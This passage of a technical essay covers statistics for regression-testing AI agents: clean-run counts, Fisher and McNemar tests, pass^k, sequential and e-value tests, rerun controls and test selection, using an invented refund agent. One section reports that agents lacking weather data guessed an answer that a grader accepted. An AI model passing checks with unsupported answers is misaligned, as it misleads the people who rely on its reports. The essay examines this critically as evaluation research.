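| Every step-level and end-to-end test | Fail any attempt to refund the wrong amount, or to pay before verifying the customer's identity |

The same code can check for forbidden actions in both kinds of test, since it only needs the proposed or attempted tool calls and the history before them. As in the original refund test, it should also count attempts that the refund tool blocks.

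A new model or a rewritten system prompt is a good reason to run the end-to-end tests without waiting for a release, because either one can also change the steps before the recorded decision.

Sometimes the step-level tests will pass but a whole task will fail. The agent has then probably made a mistake that those tests don't cover, and the new trace can supply the history for another step-level test.

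If a step-level test fails but the whole-task tests pass, the developers should check how often the new version reaches the recorded situation. If it now gets the price elsewhere and never sees a failed lookup, they can retire the old history. If it still asks for $4,815 and the tool blocks the payment, they should keep the step-level test and treat the failure as a real fault, because the block is the only thing preventing the overpayment and a later edit to the refund tool could remove it.

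## How many runs it takes to call a failure fixed

Suppose the invented shop's developers add a sentence about failed lookups to the system prompt, run the whole refund task 20 times and see no wrong refund. The original agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs, so it would also complete 20 runs without a wrong refund about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Developers who call a failure fixed may mean any of three things:

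- Nobody has seen it again.
- It happens less often than before.
- It happens less often than some rate they are willing to tolerate.

One clean run is enough for the weakest of these claims. In the refund example, it takes 38 clean runs to show that the mistake has become less common, and 149 to show that it happens in fewer than 2% of runs.

### Counting clean runs

If an agent fails with probability p and its runs don't affect one another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want an unchanged agent to have only a small chance, α, of producing such a streak. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α for n gives

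n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs, α = 5% | Clean runs, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts n at roughly 3/p for small p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Equivalently, after n clean runs the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 5% for 60 runs.

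The formula underestimates how many runs are needed if the runs are not independent. If the lookup service in the invented example tends to go down for several minutes at a time, 29 runs within the same half hour may include no failed lookups. The developers can spread the runs over several days or, better, force the lookup to fail.

### The old failure rate is an estimate too

The figure of 29 clean runs assumes that the unrepaired agent fails exactly 10% of the time. All the developers know is that it failed in 6 of 60 runs. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true rates that fit such a result:

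( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.1 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%. If the true rate were 5%, the unrepaired agent would produce 29 clean runs in a row 23% of the time. The developers would then need 59 clean runs to call the failure fixed.

This problem is much smaller when the failure is common. With the lookup forced to fail, the old agent got the refund wrong in 20 of 40 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 35% to 65%. Even at 35%, 7 clean runs are enough, only two more than at 50%.

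### Comparing two versions

*Fisher's exact test* compares two sets of runs without assuming that anyone knows the old rate. Suppose the invented agent also has a bug that makes it forget receipts. The old version forgets in 6 of 20 runs and the repaired version in 1 of 20. If the repair did nothing, the 7 failures are spread over the 40 runs by luck, like 7 marked cards in a shuffled deck that somebody deals into two piles of 20. The chance that the new version's pile has at most one of them is

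[ C(20,0) × C(20,7) + C(20,1) × C(20,6) ] / C(40,7) = 852,720 / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.046

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the one-sided *p-value*. It is the chance of a result at least this good if the repair did nothing, which is different from the chance that the repair did nothing.

The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, is about 0.09. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the repair passes the one-sided test but fails the two-sided one. A one-sided test is reasonable if the developers decided before the runs to look only for an improvement. It isn't reasonable if they chose it after seeing the 0.09, because they would then be picking whichever test gives the answer they want.

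The old version issued the wrong refund in 6 of 60 runs. For Fisher's test to show that the new version fails less often, the new version needs 38 runs without a failure. If the old failure rate were known exactly, 29 would be enough, but the test also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating that rate from 60 runs.

However, a good repair could easily fail this test. If it cut the mistake from 10% of runs to 2%, the new version would get through 38 runs without an error only 46% of the time. To plan a comparison that will probably notice a real improvement, developers can use an approximate formula for the number of runs of each version:

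n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the repair. For a 5% chance of accepting a useless repair and a 5% chance of missing a real one, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. Detecting a drop from 10% to 2% then takes 186 runs of each version. When the lookup is forced to fail, the same repair cuts the failure rate from 50% to 10%, and 23 runs of each version are enough. Fisher's test is slightly stricter than this approximation, so it needs somewhat more runs in both cases.

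The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. The same is true for whole benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 software-repair tasks takes about 9 runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

### When both versions run the same cases

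Suppose the invented shop runs 100 different support requests once on each version. The old version fails 20 of them and the new one fails 12. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09, but it treats the two sets of requests as unrelated when they are identical. Sorting the requests by both results gives more information:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 78 | 2 |
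| Old version fails | 10 | 10 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 12 requests where the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance that at most 2 of the 12 favor the old version would then be (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹², or about 0.02, so the same scores as before are now fairly convincing evidence of an improvement. The table also gives the fix rate, the share of old failures that now pass (10 of 20), and the regression rate, the share of old passes that now fail (2 of 80).

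Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether faster ways of running a model had made it worse. One method, which stored some intermediate numbers less precisely, lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 0.79 percentage points. A test that treated the two sets of answers as independent did not detect the change, while the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They calculate that ignoring the pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

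They also recommend dropping cases on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and don't affect the result. That makes sense for measuring a small overall decline, but it is bad advice for a regression suite, where a test that has passed for a year is kept in case a later change breaks it.

When developers run several trials per case, they have to reduce the trials to one result per case before using McNemar's test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as passed only if it passed in every run, then tests whether more tasks changed from failed to passed than from passed to failed.

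### Passing every time

For a support agent, the chance of getting a long series of requests right matters more than the chance of getting one right. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of this called *pass^k*, the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is pᵏ. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of the time passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time.

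Developers can estimate pass^k from n trials with c passes:

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

This is the share of all groups of k trials that contain only passes. The unrepaired refund agent passed 54 of 60, so its estimated pass^10 is 32%. Computing (54/60)¹⁰ instead gives 35%, and this method's estimates are a little too high on average. But the first formula gives zero whenever there are fewer than k passes, so it can't distinguish between agents on hard tasks.

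Both estimates assume that earlier attempts don't change the external state for later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Developers must therefore reset the test environment before each trial.

An average pass rate can be a poor guide to pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds and insurance claims. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more trials than GPT-6 Astra (61.9% against 58.3%) but had a much lower pass^20 (22.0% against 46.9%). Astra passed 231 tasks all 20 times and failed 147 every time, so its results were consistent on most tasks. Sol passed only 82 tasks every time and had mixed results on most of the rest.

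Developers should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If every task had the same 58.3% chance of passing, pass^20 would be about 0.002%.

A task that passes all 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, according to the formula for clean runs. That is higher than the failure rate of the original refund bug.

### Testing one run at a time

All the tests so far set the number of runs in advance, which can waste runs because a useless repair often fails within the first few. With the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for checking factory goods, a developer checks the evidence after each run and stops when there is enough to decide.

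The invented shop's developers first choose two failure rates to tell apart, such as 10% for an unrepaired agent and 2% for a repaired one. They then keep a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 2% to how likely they would be at 10%. The ratio starts at 1 and changes after each run:

- After a clean run, they multiply it by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09.
- After a wrong refund, they multiply it by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2.

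Let α be the tolerated chance of accepting an unrepaired agent, and β the tolerated chance of rejecting a repaired one. The developers accept the repair when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and reject it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19.

The test accepts an agent when the ratio reaches the upper limit of 19. Every series of runs that ends this way is at least 19 times as likely with a 2% agent as with a 10% agent. The test must therefore accept the 2% agent at least 19 times as often. If it accepts the 2% agent 95% of the time, it can accept the 10% agent at most 5% of the time, which is why the limit is 19. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

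If no run fails, the developers can accept the repair after 35 runs, because ln 19 / ln(0.98/0.90) = 34.6. A wrong refund divides the likelihood ratio by 5, which cancels about 19 clean runs, so with one failure they need 54 clean runs in total. Two failures in the first five runs are enough to reject the repair.

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need 89 runs and accept the repair if at most 4 failed. The sequential test takes a little over 50 runs on average if the agent's failure rate is 2%, and between 30 and 40 if it is still 10%.

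This test only distinguishes between the two rates. It will accept an agent that fails 5% of the time about as often as it rejects one, and 35 clean runs are consistent with any failure rate up to about 8%. To claim a rate below 2%, developers still need 149 clean runs.

### Why an ordinary test can't stop at a good moment

The developers can't get the same savings by running the agent until they see 29 clean runs in a row, because an unrepaired agent will eventually produce such a streak by luck. At a 10% failure rate, the chance of at least one such streak is about 5% in the first 29 runs and about 35% in the first 100. Checking Fisher's p-value after every run and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 has the same problem.

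*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people often stop evaluations early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model, and that statistical tests designed for a fixed number of runs aren't valid if the decision to stop depends on the data.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses *e-values* to control false alarms no matter how the tester chooses cases or when they stop. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the claim that nothing has improved. If that claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

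The running ratio for the refund agent is a bet of this kind. If the agent still fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier per run is 0.9 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.1 × (0.02/0.10) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, so the bet is fair. The developers can therefore check the ratio as often as they like, pause when the budget runs out, and continue later. If they accept the repair only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting an unrepaired agent is at most 5%. Reaching 20 takes 36 clean runs instead of 35.

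Another approach is to stop running trials once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for each test item and for groups of items. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials while changing the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

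Sampling may stop too early to catch a rare event. To reduce that risk, when a model's success rate appears to be below 1%, optstop by default treats its estimate as five times less precise than it is and so keeps sampling. Pilditch designed this to catch dangerous abilities that a model shows only occasionally. In a regression test, the rare event is a failure, and a pass rate of 99.5% would not trigger this adjustment. The invented shop would have to score wrong refunds as "successes" to benefit from it.

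### Whole suites of tests

Suppose the invented shop has 200 tests, and each passes 99% of the time on an unchanged agent. The chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so 87% of suite runs will have at least one failure even when nothing is wrong.

One remedy that takes little extra compute is to rerun each failed test 20 times and raise an alarm only if at least 2 of the reruns fail. The original failure doesn't count, because it is why the test was rerun. With this rule, an unchanged suite raises a false alarm in only about 3% of suite runs. A test that has started failing half the time will almost certainly trigger the alarm if it is rerun, but it has only a 50% chance of failing the initial run and being rerun at all. Tests for serious mistakes should therefore run several times from the start, since five initial runs would raise the chance of at least one failure to 97%.

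When developers compute a p-value for every test, they also have to correct for the number of tests. The simplest way, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. *Holm's method* checks the p-values from smallest to largest. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests for the first p-value and by one less each time after that, and it stops at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

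The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of all alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that one and every smaller one.

Here are the limits for four tests with made-up p-values:

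| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.03 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alarms | 1 | 2 | 3 |

I would be wary of applying any of these blindly to a large suite, because they can hide serious regressions. 

With 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.00025. If the repaired refund test had passed all 20 earlier trials, it would have to fail 10 of 20 new trials for Fisher's test to detect a regression, compared with 5 of 20 without the correction.

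The invented shop can reduce this problem by dividing the 0.05 unevenly, if it does so before seeing the results. For example, ten tests for costly mistakes could share 0.045 and the other 190 could share 0.005. The refund test would then raise an alarm at 7 failures out of 20.

More tests make the suite's average score more precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that the random noise in an average shrinks as the total number of runs across all cases grows, so extra runs per case add little when there are already many cases. But the other 199 tests reveal almost nothing about how often the agent pays out the wrong amount in the refund test.

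### How much failure to tolerate

The tolerated failure rate should depend on how much harm the failure does. If the invented shop can tolerate an agent that forgets to thank one customer in five, 14 runs without that failure are enough to show that the agent forgets less often than that.

A wrong refund costs the shop $4,753. To keep the average loss below $1 per request, the agent may make this mistake in at most one request in 4,753, and it would take about 14,000 clean runs to show that it meets this limit. Forcing the lookup to fail in every run reduces this to about 2,800, because the lookup fails in only a fifth of ordinary requests. That is still a lot of runs for one test, and the developers would have to repeat them whenever they changed the model or the prompt.

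It makes more sense to block rare, expensive mistakes in ordinary code, as the limit in the refund tool does. The developers can then accept a higher rate of attempted wrong refunds from the model, since an attempt no longer costs $4,753.

The choice of α should also depend on the potential harm. A team that would lose a lot by releasing a fix that doesn't work might choose 1% instead of 5%, which raises the number of clean runs needed to rule out a 10% failure rate from 29 to 44.

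### AgentAssay and testing from old traces

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines many of these methods in a testing tool for agents. It compares each test's Wilson interval with a required pass rate. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above that rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. When the result is inconclusive, a person reviews the release. This design is sensible because a forced choice between pass and fail would often be a guess.

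To compare two versions, AgentAssay requires both a small p-value and a difference large enough to matter. It can also use Wald's sequential test and Holm's correction.

Bhardwaj evaluated the tool with five models and three kinds of agent, in 7,605 trials that cost $227. The sequential test needed 22 trials where a fixed test used 100, or 78% fewer, but every agent passed every trial in this comparison. A sequential test with no failures always stops after the same number of runs, just as the refund test would always stop after 35, so the 78% follows from the chosen settings. It doesn't show how much the method reduces the number of trials when agents sometimes fail, or whether it catches a real regression. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

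AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But no pass rate had changed, so the pass-rate tests had nothing to detect. A fingerprint can change because the agent has become worse, or just because it now writes shorter replies. A changed fingerprint is therefore a good reason to read some traces, but not enough to block a release.

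The boldest claim is that the full system saves 100% of the cost by analysing old traces without running the agent. Old traces do have some uses. The invented shop could search them for payments made before an identity check, test a new grader on them, or use them as the old version's results in Fisher's test. That last use can halve the number of new runs if the model and the environment haven't changed since the traces were recorded.

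But old traces don't show how a changed model or prompt behaves, so a regression test needs new runs of the new version, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. AgentAssay can also count earlier results toward a sequential test, but its error guarantee then holds only if the old and new versions have similar pass rates, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

If the invented shop rewrote its system prompt and reanalysed the original 60 traces, it would find the same 6 wrong refunds, whether the new prompt fixed the mistake or made it twice as common.

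## Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Suppose a developer at the invented shop adds a sentence about failed lookups to the system prompt, reruns the customer's request once, and sees a correct $62 refund. The old prompt would have produced the same result nine times in ten, so this pass is almost no evidence that the new sentence helped.

### Why failed cases improve by themselves

Developers choose a case for repair because it failed, but the failure may have been partly bad luck. That luck usually doesn't repeat, so the case tends to do better on the next run even if nobody changes anything. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

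Suppose the invented shop has a suite of 1,000 requests. The agent always fails 20 of them, fails each of another 800 one time in ten, and never fails the remaining 180. One run should produce about 100 failures: the 20 requests that always fail and about 80 of the 800 that sometimes do. If the developers rerun only those 100 on the unchanged agent, about 72 will pass, which looks like a 72% repair rate. But a rerun of the whole suite would again produce about 100 failures, because about 72 requests that passed the first time would now fail.

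Trying several repairs and keeping the best one causes the same problem. When the lookup always fails, the unrepaired agent still gets the refund right half the time. If the developers test ten useless sentences with ten runs each, there's a 43% chance that at least one sentence gets eight or more refunds right. The best-scoring sentence therefore needs to be tested again on a fresh set of runs.

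### Rerunning the unchanged version

The remedy is a *control*, in which the developers run the unchanged version from the same starting point and as many times as the changed one. If the new prompt gets 38 of 40 refunds right and the old prompt gets 20 of 40, the new sentence has raised the success rate by 45 percentage points. Without the control, the developers might attribute the entire 95% success rate to it. Alternating the two versions also helps, because a slowdown at the model's provider then affects both equally.

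*ReplayRCA* uses such a control to score the repairs that models propose. It continues the run five times from the replacement action and five times from the original one. The benchmark contains 62 failures from a simulated back office, all of which the agent rarely avoided when restarted. Even so, when the original action was replayed at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

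In one of these cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. One model proposed a different refund amount. All five continuations with that change failed, while three of the five control continuations succeeded, so the repair may have been harmful rather than just useless. Seven other models rewrote the agent's final email, which raised successes from one in five to all five. Five continuations are too few to settle a single case, so the average over all 62 cases is more informative.

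The right control depends on the change. *ReplayRCA* swaps one action for another, so repeating the original action is a fair comparison, but it would be misleading for a new prompt. If the invented shop forced its old agent to repeat the $4,815 refund, every control run would fail, and a useless sentence added to the prompt would seem to help half the time. The old agent has to be free to make the decision again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a control that keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model reads at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited text. Full reruns are harder to interpret because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

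Adding text of any kind to a prompt might also change what a model does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore include a placebo among their proposed comparisons, giving the model an equally long but inert history. For the invented shop, the placebo could be a sentence about opening hours.

### 536 failures and their reruns

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent success of repair methods comes from rerunning. The researchers studied *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents share a task, by running 200 web tasks on each of three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failed run where somebody could have corrected the mistake, and a fourth made the final decision.

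The SymTrace system returns recorded results up to the marked step and then lets the agents continue live. Its evaluation compared this with a plain rerun from the beginning, using three runs of each per failure.

| | Plain rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all runs | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three runs | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Replay often helped only modestly because there were few recorded events to reuse. In 71% of cases, SymTrace could reuse only two or three, and its advantage over a plain rerun was about 10 percentage points. When it could reuse nine or more, the advantage was about 26 points. The live part of a replay could also differ from the original run for reasons outside the agents. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests.

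About a third of the plain reruns didn't repeat the original failure, but most of those failed in some other way and very few succeeded. The absence of the original failure therefore isn't enough to show that a case was repaired.

Luan and colleagues then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts per case | Cases repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to the last step, then general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
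| Replay to a random step, then general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, then specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

In self-reflection, the agents saw their failed answer and had to consider what was wrong with it before starting again. The critic's advice was a fixed instruction to check assumptions and evidence. Both methods repaired fewer cases than a plain rerun, although the differences were small enough to be chance. A developer who had tried only self-reflection would have seen 23 failures turn into successes and might well have credited the method.

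SymTrace, the most successful method, looks for symptoms such as a repeated request or a final answer that follows an unresolved error. Fixed rules flag a step, and a language model confirms or rejects the flag. SymTrace then replays the run up to that step and adds an instruction describing the symptom and the evidence for it. One such intervention per case repaired 108 cases, while up to three plain reruns repaired 37.

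The random-step control suggests that most of these 108 repairs weren't luck. But the targeted method differs from that control in both the step it chooses and the advice it gives. Luan and colleagues report no repair rate for replaying the same suspicious steps without advice, so it's unclear how much the advice contributed.

They also reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 successes failed at least once. At that rate, rerunning the successes once would turn about 28 of them into failures, offsetting most of the 37 repairs from plain reruns. A study that reruns only failures cannot measure these losses. Luan and colleagues tried the targeted method only on failed runs, so its effect on runs that would have succeeded is unknown.

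### A correct answer with nothing behind it

One CrewAI task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the weather records in the original run or in any of the attempted repairs. With self-reflection and with the critic's advice, the agents replied that they couldn't determine the rate, and the grader failed them. In a plain rerun, they answered 30% and admitted that they were relying on general historical patterns. The grader accepted this because 30% was the expected answer.

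The agents still couldn't get the data, which was the original problem. Asking the same question about another city would probably have exposed this, and checking the trace for the evidence behind an answer would have done so immediately.

Another case raises doubts about the test environment. The agents had to work out what refund a customer should expect for cancelled orders, but the shop's address was an unfilled placeholder, so they could not open the site. They answered 58.99 instead of 406.53. Better reasoning could not have fixed this run, and the agents could have passed only by guessing.

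The records also list only 1,021 API calls for the plain reruns, although the 499 unrepaired cases had three attempts each, or 1,497 in total. Many attempts must have ended without any recorded call, which is strange for tasks that require browsing. I would therefore treat the exact repair rates with caution and expect longer, working runs to give different ones.

All the experiments used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on benchmark tasks. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its verdicts found 5 wrong and 3 unclear. In all 5 errors, the judge had labeled a repeat of the same failure as a different one, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher than reported.

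### Finding the step that mattered

Controls can also help locate a mistake. Developers change one step of a failed run, let the agent continue many times, and compare the results with continuations that leave the step unchanged. *Causal Agent Replay* starts with the smallest possible change. It keeps the earlier steps as recorded, reruns one decision with the same model, and continues live from there.

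In the invented refund run, with a lookup that always fails, this would give:

| First decision made again | Runs ending in the wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Ask for the price | 50% |
| Refund $4,815 | 50% |
| Tell the customer | 100% |

Asking for the price was sensible, but repeating that decision seems to help because the agent then makes every later decision again too. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore picks the latest step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is the decision to refund $4,815, because the money has already gone by the time the agent writes to the customer.

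This rule can't divide responsibility between two steps. Suppose the invented agent had a second model call to approve refunds, so that the shop overpays only if the first call writes the wrong amount and the second approves it. If each call independently goes wrong 30% of the time, rerunning both cuts the chance of overpaying from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Rerunning only the approval cuts it to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The two drops add up to 161 points, but the chance of overpaying can't fall by more than 100.

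*Causal Agent Replay* avoids this double counting by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. Keeping the first call's mistake raises the risk by 21 points (from 9% to 30%) if the agent redoes the approval step, and by 70 points (from 30% to 100%) if the recorded approval is kept. The mistake's share is the average of those increases, 45.5 points. The approval gets the same share, and together they account for the full 91-point increase. In an artificial test with the same total, the software estimated shares of 44 and 45 points for the two responsible steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

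That test had a known answer, which makes it good for finding errors in the method. But *Causal Agent Replay* was validated only on artificial models of this kind, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. It has not yet been shown to find the cause of a real agent's failure at a reasonable cost.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested guesses about real failures. Their system splits a failed run into rounds, each with a plan and the steps that follow it. A language model names a likely mistake in each round and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The agents then continue from the saved state three times, with one of four verdicts:

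- **Validated:** at least two runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer succeed, but at least two follow the new instruction and get more than 20% further.
- **Refuted:** at least two follow the instruction without getting that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two sets of difficult web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on mathematics problems in a different framework. On the web tasks, between 29% and 67% of the guesses were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. These failures can still lead to useful repairs. In one case, the agents had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved how the agents read PDFs, three previously inconclusive cases succeeded.

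However, Ma and colleagues do not report how often the agent succeeds when a run continues without the edit. If an agent would succeed one time in five anyway, a useless edit would still be "validated" about 10% of the time. For the invented refund agent, it would be validated half the time. With four rounds per failed case, roughly the average on one of their sets, the first agent's chance of at least one false validation would rise to about 36%. The model that writes the new instruction is also given the correct answer. Its prompt forbids revealing the answer, but the answer could still guide the instruction, and a developer with a new incident may not have it.

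*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more generous rule, holding a step responsible if any one of three replacements turns failure into success. If each live continuation has a one in five chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time. The comparison also sets the original agent's repair rate to zero by definition instead of rerunning the agent. On three of its four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* used a model to predict the outcome of each repair instead of running the repair.

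Even with a good control, a successful intervention doesn't prove that developers have found where the problem began. In *ReplayRCA*'s example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could fix the run. The first is probably the better permanent repair, because correcting one customer's payment won't help the next customer.

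### What a repair report should contain

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that an explanation of an agent's failure should be based on runs with and without the suspected cause, and on a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. None of the earlier methods they discuss, including DoVer and *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such a rate.

For a repair, developers also need to report what happened to cases that already worked. Here is what the invented shop could write, with invented results:

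| Evidence | Refund repair |
|---|---|
| Change | One new sentence in the system prompt; same model, tools and scaffold |
| Starting point | The customer's message, a fresh copy of the shop's database, and a lookup that always fails |
| Match with the incident | The old agent overpays in half of test runs, as it did after 6 of the 12 original failed lookups |
| Control | Old prompt: 20 wrong refunds in 40 new trials |
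| Repaired version | New prompt: 2 wrong refunds in 40 trials, alternating with the control |
| Unresolved trials | One provider outage with each prompt; both trials repeated |
| How it passed | Traces of the 38 passes show a second lookup or a handover, and no blocked attempt to overpay |
| Cases that already worked | 100 ordinary refunds with each prompt: 3 failures with the old one, 4 with the new one |
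| Other repairs tried | Four other sentences; all 80 trials above took place after the developers had chosen this one |
| Information used | The incident's trace, but none of the held-out variants |

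## What software regression-testing research offers

Each repaired failure adds a test, so the suite can soon cost more to run than its developers can afford. Bhardwaj gives the example of 50 tests with 100 trials each. If each trial of a complex agent costs $5 to $15, checking a single change costs $25,000 to $75,000.

Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Yoo and Harman divide the research on it into three parts:

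- **Selection** means finding the tests that a particular change could affect.
- **Minimisation** means removing redundant tests.
- **Prioritisation** means ordering the tests so that faults show early, in case testing has to stop before the end.

### Which tests a change can affect

In ordinary software, test selection usually starts from a record of which code each test runs. If a programmer edits the function that calculates postage, the tests that never run that function can wait.

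*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) explains that such records are often too inaccurate, or impractical to collect, in large systems with several programming languages and many separate services. Some companies therefore train a model to predict which tests a change is likely to break. *Predictive Test Selection* (2018) describes one that Facebook trained on a large set of past test results. It halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes, and developers still heard about more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. Facebook also ran all the tests every few hours to catch what the model had missed.

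The second percentage is probably higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. If the model missed each failure independently 5% of the time, it would miss a change that breaks three tests only once in 8,000 times. But a test made from an agent's incident may be the only one that can detect that mistake. If that is true of the invented shop's $4,815 refund, the model would have a 5% chance of missing the mistake when it happened again. The shop would do better to run its few tests for expensive mistakes on every change and select from the rest.

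For an agent, traces can replace the record of which code each test runs. If the invented shop changes the code inside its refund tool, only tests in which the agent calls that tool can be affected. The agent doesn't always make the same calls, so the developers need several traces of each test to identify the affected ones. If the agent calls the tool in 20% of a test's runs, there is a 33% chance that five traces of that test will contain no call.

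This doesn't work for changes to the model or its input. A new tool description, system prompt or model can alter the agent's first decision, so it could affect any test, even one that has never used the tool.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, measured how widely such changes spread. They divided the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into small groups with similar behaviour, then compared a coding agent's failures in each group before and after four changes:

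| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt: new format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Model: Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The first edit mainly changed when and how the agent should hand in finished work, yet more than half of the groups got worse. Someone reading the edit would probably have struggled to pick the right tests. The other three edits raised the total score but made some groups worse.

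Some of these declines are probably due to chance. Groups had as few as five tasks, and any rise in failures counted as a decline. Muse and colleagues also formed the groups so that the old agent passed nearly all the tasks in a group or failed nearly all of them. A group with only passes can't improve. If such a group has five tasks that each pass 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails on the next run, even if the agent hasn't changed.

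To find the affected groups, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each on the new version, then ranks the groups by how much the agent's results and behaviour have changed. With one task per group, its rankings scored 8% to 34% better than a random order on a measure of how early the worse groups appear. With four, they scored 37% to 46% better. But four tasks from each of 52 groups make 208 runs, more than 40% of the suite, before the developers see the ranking.

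### Running a sample of the suite

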